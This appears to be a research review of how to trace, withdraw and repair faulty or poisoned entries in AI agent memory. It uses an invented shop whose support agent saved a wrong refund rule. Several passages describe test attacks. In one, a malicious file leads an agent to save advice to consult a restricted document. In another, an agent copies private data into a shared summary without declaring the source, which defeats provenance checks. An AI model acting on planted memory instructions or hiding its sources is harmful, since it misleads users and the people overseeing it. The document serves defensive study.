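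A label can disappear over several steps when it depends on estimated weights. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights declined from 0.9 at the first step to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The label disappeared at the third step with the threshold τ set to 0.5, and at the fifth with τ set to 0.3. A lower threshold preserves the label for more steps but also marks more entries that were merely in the prompt.

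When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. The shop would do better to record the origin as unknown, since a missing link is not evidence that an entry is sound. A stricter setting has a similar effect by refusing sensitive actions that rely on an entry without parents, but it also blocks some legitimate actions, such as sending an email that a user directly asked the agent to remember to send.

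MemLineage also requires each writer to sign its entries cryptographically, so the software can check who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it since. In tests, three kinds of fixed, simulated attack all succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that used an unregistered writer, but signatures combined with parent records stopped all three.

Another test closely resembles the problem of A's 60 entries. An agent summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. When the system checked only signatures, it trusted the summary because a legitimate writer had signed it. Once the document was also recorded as the summary's parent, the system traced the summary back to it and blocked the action that relied on the summary.

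When this test was repeated with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unsafe action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, though the samples are small. The main tests gave every retrieved parent full weight, so they show that the rule works when the software knows the parents, but not how accurately a language model would identify them. Saving and signing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, so the added processing is unlikely to deter anyone from using MemLineage.

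### Reconstructing links from logs

An operator who kept detailed logs but no labels may be able to recover some links afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's logs to determine whether untrusted material influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It builds a graph of what the agent read, saved and retrieved. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the text's labels with it and restores them on retrieval, even days later in another session.

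When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the action's content with each source that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. It also compares short passages separately, because a comparison with a long web page as a whole can miss one relevant paragraph.

If nothing matches, NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained neutral text. This can catch influence that doesn't show in the wording. For example, A might read B's 60-day rule and save "Refund approved for order 733", which doesn't mention 60 days. The answer is a model's prediction, and the confidence stated with it is not a measured probability.

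Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to an action. It found about 187 of the 200 real flows (93.5% recall), with 16 false alarms (92.1% precision). Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system called FIDES. The gap may be smaller on other data, because the researchers built the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint handles, and FIDES does not carry labels from one session to the next.

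By default, NeuroTaint checks for influence when an agent acts, but the shop needs to know what influenced each saved entry. Operators can add their own sources and sensitive actions, so the shop could add writing to memory as a sensitive action. The shop should also be careful with matches based on meaning. In the MemStrata tests, contradictory statements scored about as similar as duplicates, so A's correct "30 days" could match B's "60 days". Such a match shows that two entries concern the same subject, but someone would still have to compare the figures.

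### Finding entries that are out of date

A record of versions can also reveal entries that depended on something that has since changed. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a memory that saves a key with each derived entry. The key records how many times each input had changed, the version of any definition the entry relied on, and which model wrote the entry. If any of these no longer matches the current state, the memory marks the entry as out of date.

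Suppose the shop stores a list of orders that customers can still return, calculated from the order records and the refund period. Version 1 of the period is 30 days, B's version 2 is 60 days, and version 3 is the shop's correction. Any list with version 2 in its key is out of date, even if A calculated it. The shop can find these lists without tracing what A read from B.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a year of simulated records for each of 20 people, including emails, calendars and contacts. Each person's memory had 48 derived entries. Six of these depended on the person's own definitions, such as who counts as an important contact. The team changed or deleted some records, changed some definitions, and compared two kinds of key:

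- **The source key** counted every change to a whole source, such as the calendar. It missed at most 0.6% of the entries that had become wrong, but also marked more than 99% of those that had not changed.
- **The citation key** followed only the records that the model had cited. It missed 16.9% of the changed entries after the team revised records, and 32.4% after they changed definitions.

The trade-off resembles the one between session and entry labels. Using the source key was close to rebuilding the whole memory every time. The citation key detected all 222 changes that a new definition caused directly. Most of its misses came from records that became relevant later, just as a list of returnable orders cannot cite an order that hasn't been placed yet. A key based on the true dependencies marked far fewer unchanged entries, but the researchers could build it only because they had generated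 the data and knew what each entry depended on.

Including the writer in the key would help after a rollback, because switching from B's model to A's would mark everything B's model had derived. Naming only the model would not help if A and B used the same one with different prompts, so the shop should put the full release and prompt version in the key. It should also include the keys in any backup or export. When Xu and colleagues moved a memory to another system without its keys, the new system detected none of the later changes.

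Detecting an outdated entry doesn't guarantee a correct replacement. After a definition changed, adding the source key improved accuracy on the changed entries by only 0.2 percentage points when the model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote them, but by 26.9 points when a program calculated the answers exactly. Stronger models did better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly rewrote 91.8% of the changed entries that relied on definitions, but it had to read every relevant record. A program is cheaper and safer for entries like the list of returnable orders.

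### When the suspect is the organisation's own agent

MemLineage, NeuroTaint and the Trojan Hippo policy all treat outside text as the danger and the agent's model as trustworthy, so all three could miss B's error. Suppose B reads the shop's correct policy page, confuses two numbers and saves "60 days". MemLineage would label the entry trusted because its only source was trusted. The Trojan Hippo policy would not mark it as tainted unless B had also read the inbox or a tainted entry. NeuroTaint would have no untrusted source to trace.

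The labelling rule therefore has to allow taint to come from the writer, as own(e) does in the formula above. MemLineage's rule takes labels only from parents, so the shop would have to add a term for the release that wrote the entry.

Timing is another difference. An email from a stranger is untrusted when it arrives, but the shop trusted B for ten days. It can't label B's entries as tainted when B writes them, so it should record every version that contributed to each entry and decide later which ones to suspect. The label is then a set of versions, and the join combines the parents' sets with the writer's own version:

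| Entry | Versions that contributed |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | A |
| 2 | B |
| 3, 5 and 6 | A, B |

When the shop withdraws B, it searches for every set that contains B and gets entries 2, 3, 5 and 6, the same four as before. If it later finds that prompt 31 was also faulty, it can search for that prompt too, provided it recorded prompts in the same way.

B's signature on "60 days" is valid but, like the signature on a revoked policy, shows only who wrote the entry. To use signatures for tracing, the shop should give each release its own signing key, because a single "support agent" key would not distinguish B's entries from A's. MemLineage discards any retrieved entry whose signature it cannot verify, so removing B's key from the register should hide all 5,000 of B's entries at once. That could help in an emergency, but it has the same drawbacks as deleting everything B wrote.

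The shop also shouldn't rely on B's account of what influenced its entries, because any parent weights that B's model estimated may be faulty too. If the shop keeps the full list of retrieved entries, another model can estimate the weights again, or the shop can count every parent instead.

Finally, B may have changed entries that existed before the trial. If an update replaces the writer's name, an entry A wrote will look as if B created it, and the shop might delete it. The software should save B's edit as a new version with the previous text as its parent, so the shop can see what B changed and which version to restore.

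## Which consequences of a faulty entry must be removed, and which can stay?

A taint label marks the entries a fault could have reached, but some of those entries are still correct. Suppose a customer asks to return a kettle 20 days after delivery. Version A reads B's 60-day rule in the memory store and also opens the shop's policy page, which gives 30 days. It then saves "Order 840 qualifies for a refund" and cites both. B's rule is false, but the new entry is true because the request is within the 30-day limit. If the shop deletes every entry that B's rule could have reached, it loses this one too, and the customer may have to explain her request again.

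### Support from more than one source

The problem is much older than language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that store each belief with the reasons for it. According to *From Doyle to AGM*, a 2026 survey of this research, each belief is either IN or OUT, and its justifications record which combinations of other beliefs support it. A belief can stay IN as long as every belief in at least one of those combinations is IN.

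The kettle entry has two such combinations:

- B's 60-day rule and the delivery date;
- the policy page and the delivery date.

The entry stays because removing B's rule breaks only one of the two combinations that support it. "Customer 204 has 60 days to return her lamp" goes OUT because its only supporting combination is B's rule and the order record. A taint label would mark both entries.

Counting the sources that remain is simpler but less accurate. The system in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses such counts to separate entries that depend only on deleted memories from entries that also have other sources. After the shop deleted B's rule, the lamp entry would still have the order record as a source, but that record doesn't support the 60 days.

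If the justifications are correct, software can work out what to retract. According to *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), earlier research settled how to do this, although finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An agent's log usually lacks such justifications, so the paper has a model list the combinations of evidence that support each item in a knowledge graph, then tests the list by removing some evidence and rerunning the same model. If the model still produces the item, the item can stay. Asking a second model whether the remaining evidence supports the item is a different test, because the original model might never have drawn that conclusion from it.

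### MemoRepair: withdraw everything, then rebuild

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, avoid having to decide at the start which affected entries are sound. Their system does the following:

1. It follows the recorded links from the faulty entry and hides everything they lead to.
2. It decides how to rebuild each hidden entry. It can recalculate a stored result, have a model rewrite a summary or procedure, or retrain a skill stored in a model's weights. If none of these is possible, the entry stays out.
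3. It chooses which of the possible repairs are worth their cost.
4. It carries out the repairs in order, starting with entries that others need.
5. It tests each new version and republishes those that pass. Failed versions stay hidden, along with anything that relies on them.

MemoRepair rebuilds entries using only those that the fault didn't reach, those it has already rebuilt, and any correction that an operator supplied. The kettle entry would disappear for a while and could return once the system had rebuilt it from the policy page. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, skipping the withdrawal made repairs almost twice as fast, but the agent could use every affected entry until the repair finished.

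### Choosing which entries to repair

For the third step, each entry *i* has a value *wᵢ* and a repair cost *cᵢ*. The variable *xᵢ* is 1 if MemoRepair repairs the entry and 0 if it leaves the entry withdrawn. The system chooses these variables to maximise

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* − λ Σ *cᵢxᵢ*

where λ sets how heavily cost counts against value. The choice has to satisfy three constraints:

- *xᵢ* ≤ *vᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is 1 if the repair is possible and 0 if it isn't;
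- *xᵢ* ≤ *xⱼ* whenever entry *i* needs the rebuilt version of entry *j*;
- *xᵢ* is either 0 or 1, so the system can't repair half an entry.

Here is an invented case with three withdrawn entries, all repairable, and λ set to 0.5:

| Entry | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a customer's case | 2 | 8 | −2 | Nothing |
| The same customer's profile | 9 | 6 | 6 | The rebuilt summary |
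| Weekly list of refund questions | 1 | 8 | −3 | Nothing |

Three entries allow eight selections, and the constraints rule out the two that include the profile without the summary. The best of the other six is to repair the summary and the profile, which scores −2 + 6 = 4. The summary lowers the score, but the profile can't be repaired without it. Repairing all three entries scores 1, and repairing none scores 0. If the shop counted cost twice as heavily, with λ at 1, repairing the summary and profile would score −3, and all three entries would stay withdrawn.

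Thirty entries would allow more than a billion selections, so MemoRepair solves the problem as a minimum cut. The problem can be drawn as a network of pipes carrying water from a source to a drain. A pipe with a capacity of 6 runs from the source to the profile. A pipe with a capacity of 2 runs from the summary to the drain, and one with a capacity of 3 runs from the list to the drain. A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from the profile to the summary, because the profile needs the summary.

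A cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops all flow from source to drain, and a minimum cut has the smallest total capacity. Here the minimum cut is the pipe from the summary to the drain, which has capacity 2, while the pipe into the profile has capacity 6. The profile and the summary remain connected to the source, so they are the entries to repair. The unlimited pipe ensures that no minimum cut separates the profile from the summary it needs. Known algorithms find minimum cuts efficiently, and the answer is exact for the given values, costs and λ. But someone has to set those numbers, and it isn't obvious how much a customer's profile is worth.

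### How much MemoRepair brought back

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which agents call online tools, and MemoryArena, which has longer tasks that depend on memory. They deleted a source entry, corrected one, or changed a tool's interface (a migration), then checked what happened to everything derived from what they had changed.

Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep/Graphiti, left 69.8–94.3% of the affected entries available. MemoRepair left 0%, but this follows from its design. When the record of links is complete, the withdrawal hides every affected entry, and a system that deleted them all and repaired nothing would also score 0%. The number of entries that came back is more informative. These are the results on ToolBench, as a percentage of the entries that MemoRepair considered for repair:

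| Event | Republished by MemoRepair | Republished after trying every possible repair | MemoRepair's cost, compared with trying every repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 61% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 57% |
| Migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 66% |

Choosing repairs by minimum cut reduced the repair cost by at least a third and lost only two to four percentage points. A simpler rule, picking the repairs with the highest ratio of value to cost, did worse after a correction, republishing 41.2% at 62% of the full cost.

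But more than half of the candidates stayed withdrawn after each kind of event, even when the system tried every repair it could. On MemoryArena, MemoRepair republished 33.1% after a correction but 5.1% after a deletion, because most results needed the deleted entry as an input. The shop knows the right refund period, so its case is a correction, but the shop should still expect to lose many of the affected entries if it uses this method.

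Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, which was higher after repair than after simple removal. They calculate it from how many entries were missing or outdated, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would do the tasks.

The final tests of each rebuilt entry are essential. Checking only the format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%. For example, a new refund rule that gave 45 days would have the right format but still be wrong. Checking only performance on earlier tasks had a false-pass rate of 29.8%, and the full set of checks had a rate of 0%.

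### Leaving supported entries in place

Wang and colleagues, who described how a false preference can spread through an agent's plans and answers, developed dependency-guided rollback repair, a method that doesn't withdraw every affected entry. It covers the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its memory. One of their test cases resembles the shop's problem.

In that case, a support agent had an accurate summary that gave a 30-day refund period, then rewrote it with 45 days. Starting from the faulty summary, the software followed only recorded dependencies and found 21 affected items, including memories, searches, claims and answers. It didn't treat a step as affected just because it came later. It deleted the faulty summary and reran the step that had written it, which produced a new summary with the correct 30 days. It left four other affected memories active because they had independent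 support. Finally, it generated a new answer for the customer.

A claim, plan or answer passes the support check if at least one of its direct sources meets all of these conditions:

- nobody has diagnosed the source as faulty;
- the source isn't itself affected by the fault;
- the source isn't a user's message, since a message prompts a step without verifying it.

A claim that order 840 qualifies for a refund would pass because it cites the policy page. But the check requires only one such source, even if that source supports only part of the content. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget. The plan stays if a sound source supports the destination, even when the budget came from the faulty memory.

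The check is even looser for stored memories, because here a user's message counts as support. The lamp entry came partly from a message by customer 204 and partly from her order record, so it could pass with the 60 days still in it. If the shop reported only B's 340 wrong entries as faulty, the check might keep many of A's 60 wrong entries.

In the tests, 141 of 143 derived memories passed the check, and the software didn't quarantine any. An unsupported memory goes into quarantine only if it repeats a specific fact from the faulty one, such as a number or a date. Repairing stored memory therefore mostly meant deleting the faults the researchers had pointed out and rerunning the steps that had produced them. The tests are weak evidence that the method can clean up derived entries.

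The support check also made little difference in these tests. When Wang and colleagues turned it off, the share of cases with a corrected answer rose from 85.3% to 88.0% (four more cases out of 150), and the share of sound memories that survived fell from 100% to 98.6%. But most of the test stores held fewer than 12 sound memories, and turning off the check would put more memories at risk in a store with thousands of linked entries.

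### A correct answer now and an error later

The 150 cases covered shopping, travel and customer support. In each, a faulty memory had changed the agent's answer, and every repair method started with the faulty memories already identified. The strongest alternative to dependency-guided repair was a language-model judge that produced a repair plan from a compact record of the failed session. With GPT-4o, dependency-guided repair corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the judge. Dependency-guided repair also averaged fewer model calls per case, 5.7 compared with the judge's 9.8.

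Deleting the faulty memory was often not enough. In one case, a memory gave a store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a different store at $66.95. The agent had to rerun the price comparison to get the right answer. Dependency-guided repair did this, and all the competing methods failed.

Wang and colleagues then tested for recurrence. They started a fresh agent with only the repaired memory and repeated the user's last request. Among the cases that each method had fixed, the error returned or the right information was missing in 26.6% after dependency-guided repair, compared with 12.1% after the judge's repair. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often the agent was right both times:

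| Model | Repair method | Answer corrected | Recurrence among corrected cases | Right both times (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dependency-guided | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Dependency-guided | 73.3% | 9.1% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Judge | 74.0% | 10.8% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dependency-guided | 66.0% | 6.1% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Judge | 61.3% | 19.6% | 49% |

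With GPT-4o, the judge performed better when recurrence was counted, but dependency-guided repair had lower recurrence with the other two models. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it is too early to say whether either method is generally better at preventing an error from returning.

How much work a method redoes seems to matter more. Dependency-guided repair reran 12.3% of the original steps with GPT-4o, and the judge reran 21.7%. When Wang and colleagues kept their own treatment of memories but reran every step they could, about 75.5% of the total, recurrence fell to 7.1%. The immediate success rate hardly changed, at 84.0%, and by the same estimate the agent would have been right both times in 78% of cases. But each case took 24 model calls.

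The selective method reruns the steps that the current answer needs, which may not include every step that should have updated the memory. Most of the faults that recurred were stale faults, where the agent had failed to replace or delete an old memory. Of the stale cases that the method fixed, 78.1% went wrong again, compared with 15.8% for corrupted summaries, 12.5% for memories that belonged to another user, and none for planted false values.

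Suppose a customer tells B her new address and B fails to save it. The repair deletes the old address, and the agent still answers her correctly because the new one is in the conversation. But unless the repair also reruns the failed update, the next session has neither address. This explanation is plausible, and the recurrence test does count a missing fact as a failure, but the experiment did not isolate it. The shop needs A to be right for months, so the extra reruns are probably worthwhile.

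Dependency-guided repair also did well on 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, LongMemEval-V2, most of which had several faulty memories. It corrected 68.0% of the answers, while the judge corrected 26.0%. Recurrence was similar, at 5.9% for dependency-guided repair and 7.7% for the judge.

### Rerunning only the steps that wrote to memory

Uyar's self-published preprint *Selective Revocation and Replay* focuses on what future sessions will read and doesn't try to correct past answers. The method revokes every saved entry that descends from a suspicious item, then reruns only the affected steps that wrote to memory, using inputs without the revoked material. If it can't clean a step's inputs, it restores an earlier checkpoint and reruns everything that followed.

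In the main tests, simple fixed rules replaced a language model, so the results are reproducible but are weak evidence of how a real agent would behave. A malicious file told the agent to consult a restricted document, and the agent saved this advice. Deleting the suspicious item, resetting the memory and revoking the item's descendants each stopped the attack, but the agent then failed every question about harmless facts it had learned.

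Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the rest stopped the attack and kept accuracy on those questions at 75%. Selective replay achieved the same with 9 model calls after detection instead of 17. The agent made 8 calls even without any repair, so selective replay seems to have added about one call, compared with nine for the checkpoint method.

Uyar also ran two of the tasks with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, three times each. The attack persisted in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with one. In a travel task, the agent had saved both the malicious advice and a correct daily meal limit of $45 for contractors. After the repair revoked four entries and reran two writing steps, the agent used the public travel policy again and still knew the meal limit. The method had looked strongest in these settings, so the perfect score shows that it can work but doesn't establish how often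 it would.

The method saved nothing when the agent kept one running summary instead of separate entries. It fell back to the checkpoint in every such case where the attack was openly worded, because a summary mixes sound and faulty material and is harder to rebuild. The shop would therefore benefit most where its agents store one fact per entry.

### MemTX: different repairs for different kinds of entry

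*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines repair with checks on new entries. An agent first saves each new entry as a draft, and MemTX checks the writer's confidence, the dates, any conflict with existing entries and the status of the draft's sources. It blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and emails, while drafts remain unchecked. If B's 60 days conflicted with a 30-day entry from an equally trusted source, MemTX would set B's draft aside for a person to review.

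When someone retracts an entry that has already passed these checks, MemTX follows the recorded links and treats each dependent item according to its type:

| Dependent item | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently |
| Summary, profile, search index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until the agent can rebuild it from the remaining sources |
| Reversible tool action | Logs an obligation to compensate for it |
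| Irreversible tool action | Logs it as an effect that nobody can undo |

MemTX makes no exception for entries with independent support. The kettle entry is a belief, so MemTX would revoke it despite the policy page, and A would have to save it again. MemTX therefore removes more than dependency-guided repair does, but it also avoids keeping an entry when the independent source supports only half of it.

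Li and colleagues used a program to check 5.5 million possible states of the system and found none in which the repair missed a recorded descendant. This is strong evidence that the bookkeeping works, but only for cases with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions.

Li and colleagues also wrote 90 test cases and compared MemTX with eight other systems on five models. MemTX carried out all the required retractions with four of the models and 95.9% with the fifth. Systems without a repair step carried out 83.3%. In 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The other systems did so in 12.5–50% of the tasks, depending on the system and the model. The tests were built around the failures that MemTX addresses, so an independent comparison could be less favourable.

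Treating each type of item differently did not change the test results. When Li and colleagues replaced this approach with a rule that revoked everything, the two models they tested succeeded and failed on exactly the same cases. However, treating the types differently also produces a record of which actions need compensation and which ones nobody can reverse. The shop would want this record if A had already paid refunds based on the 60-day rule.

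Removing a wrong entry also didn't guarantee a correct replacement. In a harder set of tests, two of the longest chains of dependent entries ended with everything withdrawn that should have been, but with no correct final belief in the store. A shop that stopped after the withdrawals would have an agent with no stated refund period.

### Diagnosed faults and recorded dependencies

All four methods need someone to identify the faulty entries first. None of them would discover that B was giving the wrong refund period, or find the 400 entries that repeat it. They also need a record of which entries came from which. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary conversations often don't identify the faulty entries or record how entries depend on each other. A dependency may appear only as a sentence in a pasted log, and a user may mention a failure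 in passing while asking about something else.

Uyar offers a short proof that repair removes all influence from the faulty entries, and its conditions show how much has to go right:

- all influence between sessions passes through saved entries that the system tracks;
- the record of dependencies is complete;
- the operator's list of suspicious items includes every real fault;
- rerunning a step with the same inputs gives the same result.

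A language model often does not meet the last condition, and the shop may not meet the others. For example, if A learned the 60 days from a shared file outside the memory store, the repair would miss that route.

A few missing dependency links can leave many affected entries available. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links before running MemoRepair, 17.7% of the affected entries remained available. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. As with taint labels, a single missing link can hide every entry derived through it.

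For the same reason, a score of zero in a test with complete records is a best case. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) also found that nothing was recoverable after deleting a source and all its known descendants, but it treats this as an idealised limit, not as proof that a real memory system has forgotten something. A survey by Ding and colleagues found no long-term case study of recovery in production, and no targets for how quickly a system should recover or how much data it may lose.

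Agents may also leave out a source when they write an entry. In one group of Li and colleagues' harder tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent declares where the information came from. GPT-5.5 didn't declare the source, so MemTX had no link to check. All nine systems failed every case in this group with all five models.

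## Can faulty content be purged from summaries, reflections and embeddings?

Agents combine entries into summaries, convert them into embeddings and learn procedures from them. Deleting the original entry often leaves these other forms unchanged.

| Form | Effect of deleting the faulty source | How to purge the form itself | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or reflection | None | Rewrite it from sound sources | Conclusions that rely on the error without stating it |
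| Vector index | Usually hides the vector from searches | Compact or rebuild the index | Vectors in old files and backups |
| Cache | None, unless the cache tracks its sources | Discard it | Answers or calculations based on the old text |
| Learned skill | None, unless the skill is linked to its sources | Remove it and the skills derived from it, then relearn | Steps that other skills copied |
| Fine-tuned weights | None | Return to earlier weights and train again | Behaviour learned from the faulty examples |

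### How many summaries an error can reach

A summary may combine dozens of entries. A reflection draws a general lesson from them, such as "Customers like to take their time over returns." Suppose a fault affects a fraction *p* of all entries, and a summary uses *n* entries picked independently at random. Each entry has a probability of 1 − *p* of being unaffected, so the probability that the summary includes at least one affected entry is

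1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the invented shop's trial, version B wrote 20% of the new entries, and 1.6% of the new entries were wrong. The formula gives these results:

| Entries per summary | Summaries that include something from B | Summaries that include a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 27.6% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 80.1% |

If the shop discarded every 20-entry summary that drew on B, it would lose nearly all of them, including the 71% or so of all summaries that used entries from B but no wrong ones. It would do better to identify the wrong entries first and then find the summaries that used them.

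Real summaries cover related entries rather than random ones, so wrong entries can cluster. A summary of refund questions might include several, while one about changes of address includes none. Fewer than 27.6% of the summaries would therefore probably be affected, but those that are may be harder to correct.

### Why whole-session summaries lose so much

The same formula helps explain a result that *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* quotes. Forgetting 1% of the turns (individual messages) in a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when a model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time.

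In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had the model Qwen2.5-7B write memories from ten long conversations totalling 5,953 turns. In one run, the model read a whole session with the three most similar memories from earlier sessions. In the other, it read four consecutive turns and no earlier memories. The researchers then picked 1% of the turns at random and erased every memory written from input that contained one of them, directly or through an earlier memory.

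For four turns, the formula gives 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, close to the measured 3.8%. Sessions averaged about 22 turns, for which the formula gives only 20%. The rest of the loss came from the earlier memories that the model read. If Tuesday's summary draws on Monday's, it depends on both days' turns, and Wednesday's may depend on all three days' turns. Through such chains, the average memory depended on 181.5 turns.

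Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because memories from early sessions depend on far fewer turns. Ameur and colleagues got 77.2% by applying the formula to each memory separately and averaging the results. The measured 73.0% is the average of three random draws.

A smaller run, with five conversations and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, shows how much the earlier memories contributed. The researchers used its log to calculate what would have happened if the model had read different material:

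| What the model reads besides the current session | Memories erased after forgetting 1% of turns |
|---|---|
| Memories from earlier sessions (the actual run) | 74.8% |
| The original turns of those earlier sessions | 59.7% |
| Nothing | 18.9% |

Like taint labels, these percentages include every memory that a forgotten turn could have influenced. When the researchers instead treated only the three most similar inputs as sources, the smaller run lost 19.4% of its memories. But with the larger model, this narrower rule left the topics of 13 of 71 planted secrets readable.

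The same problem appeared in Mem0, whose extraction model receives the last ten messages. After the researchers used their system to forget two of six messages, only 1 of 11 memories remained. In a test with 60 messages, 3 of 130 remained.

The agent's answers matched the words of the reference answers better with four-turn windows than with whole sessions. Before any forgetting, the scores were 31.8% with four-turn windows and 27.8% with whole sessions. After forgetting 1% of turns, they were 30.7% and 13.8%. The study used models with at most 7 billion parameters and questions from a benchmark about personal conversations, so a support agent might behave differently.

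Four turns are also too few for a reflection about hundreds of customers. The shop could keep narrow facts as its lasting memory and treat broad reflections as temporary, rewriting them from those facts whenever it learns of an error.

### Why raw sources make rebuilding possible

After erasing the affected memories, Ameur and colleagues had the same model write new ones from the surviving turns. Rebuilding 169 sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back up from 13.8% to 27.9%. With four-turn windows, the model had to reread only 57 short passages. The researchers could do this because they still had the original conversations and knew which ones each memory came from.

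Suppose the shop has a summary that reads "Customer 204 is happy to send her lamp back in spring." B had wrongly told her she had 60 days to return it. The summary relies on that error without stating it, so there is no phrase to search for or delete.

If the summary has links to its sources, the shop can find it through B's wrong entry and rewrite it from the customer's messages. If the shop kept the messages but not the links, it can still rebuild every summary, but that takes much more work. If it kept neither, it can only leave the summary in place, discard it or guess at a correction. Even a correct summary can't replace the messages because, as Ding and colleagues point out, summarising can drop an exact date or order number that the agent will need later.

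The shop should rebuild from customers' messages and order records, since complete transcripts could lead the model to infer B's rule again.

### Vector indexes

A vector database stores embeddings in an index designed for fast searches. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to others with similar meanings, and a search follows these links. Removing a vector could break the paths to its neighbours, so many databases mark it as deleted instead. Searches no longer return the vector, but it stays in the index file.

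Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested this with 5,000 records and deleted 10% of them:

- **ChromaDB** no longer returned the deleted records, but its files stayed the same size. The researchers read all 500 deleted vectors directly from the index file.
- **FAISS** has no delete function for the HNSW index they used. An application can only hide unwanted vectors, and the researchers recovered all of them.
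- **Weaviate** also stopped returning the records, while its files grew from 52.5 MB to 55.4 MB. The researchers couldn't extract the vectors, so the evidence here is indirect. Files can also grow before a background job has reclaimed the space.

A separate step, compaction, rewrites the index without the vectors marked as deleted and reconnects the remaining ones. Some databases run it automatically, while others need an operator to rebuild the index. Compaction doesn't change existing backups, so restoring one can bring a deleted vector back.

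As with soft revocation, a marker is enough for the refund error if every search skips marked entries. But the shop can't rely on a marker to erase someone's personal data, because software can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding.

Deleted text can also survive outside the index. Ameur and colleagues asked Mem0 to delete three memories that contained planted secrets. No live memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in Mem0's files because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design. The shop might want that history for an audit, and it doesn't harm A's answers as long as ordinary searches don't read it.

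When an entry's text changes, the shop needs to re-embed it, which means computing its vector again. If an employee changes "60 days" to "30 days" in the main database, the vector still represents the old sentence. Many vector databases also store a copy of the text beside the vector, and a search could return that old copy.

The shop must also re-embed B's entries if B used a different embedding model from A. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so A might miss B's correct entries or retrieve irrelevant ones. Re-embedding requires the entries' text, because the old vectors can't be reliably converted into new ones.

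Deleting a vector also changes which other records a search returns. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) measured this in ChromaDB and found that the change was larger than in their comparison cases for 53 of 54 pairs. With five queries, they could detect the effect with 61.1% accuracy. They treat it as a trace of the deleted record, which could matter for privacy. For the shop, it is mostly the intended result, since removing a 60-day entry lets another record into A's search results.

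### Erasing by destroying keys

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, avoids having to find every copy. It encrypts each memory with a key calculated partly from the keys of the memories and messages that its writer saw. When an operator tells LinEra to forget a message, it makes that message's key impossible to calculate. Nobody can then calculate the keys of memories derived from the message, so those memories become unreadable, even in old backups.

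The researchers planted 71 secrets, asked the system to forget them, and then searched for them as an attacker who had every file and the current keys. They recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own independent key, and none with LinEra. Most of the 67 survived because the model had copied them into other memories.

This is strong protection for private information, but it doesn't suit the refund error very well. The shop may need B's entries to find out what customers heard, and LinEra would make them permanently unreadable. LinEra also has to be in place before the fault occurs, and it doesn't cover text that someone copied out of the system earlier. If a second message repeats the same error, the operator has to forget that message too.

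### Cached answers and calculations

When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for each piece of text. A server can save these numbers in a key-value cache and reuse them, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. If someone corrects a memory, the cache may still hold numbers calculated from the old version.

A cache that requires an exact match is fairly safe, because the corrected text no longer matches the old entry. The risk is greater when software looks up cached material by a memory's name, or reuses a saved answer when a customer asks a similar question. The agent could then keep telling customers they have 60 days without searching the memory store.

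*PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) describes a prototype that links cached calculations to the memories they came from. Each memory has a versioned record containing its text, source, period of validity and links to any cached material. When someone corrects a memory, such as the outdated refund policy in Ganguly's example, the prototype follows the recorded dependencies and blocks the use of summaries, index entries and cached calculations based on the old version.

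In a 48-turn test, the system reused outdated cached material 17 times with this invalidation off and never with it on. It processed three corrections in an average of 1.09 milliseconds each. The test used a simulated model, so its speed figures don't show how much time PlaceMem would save in practice.

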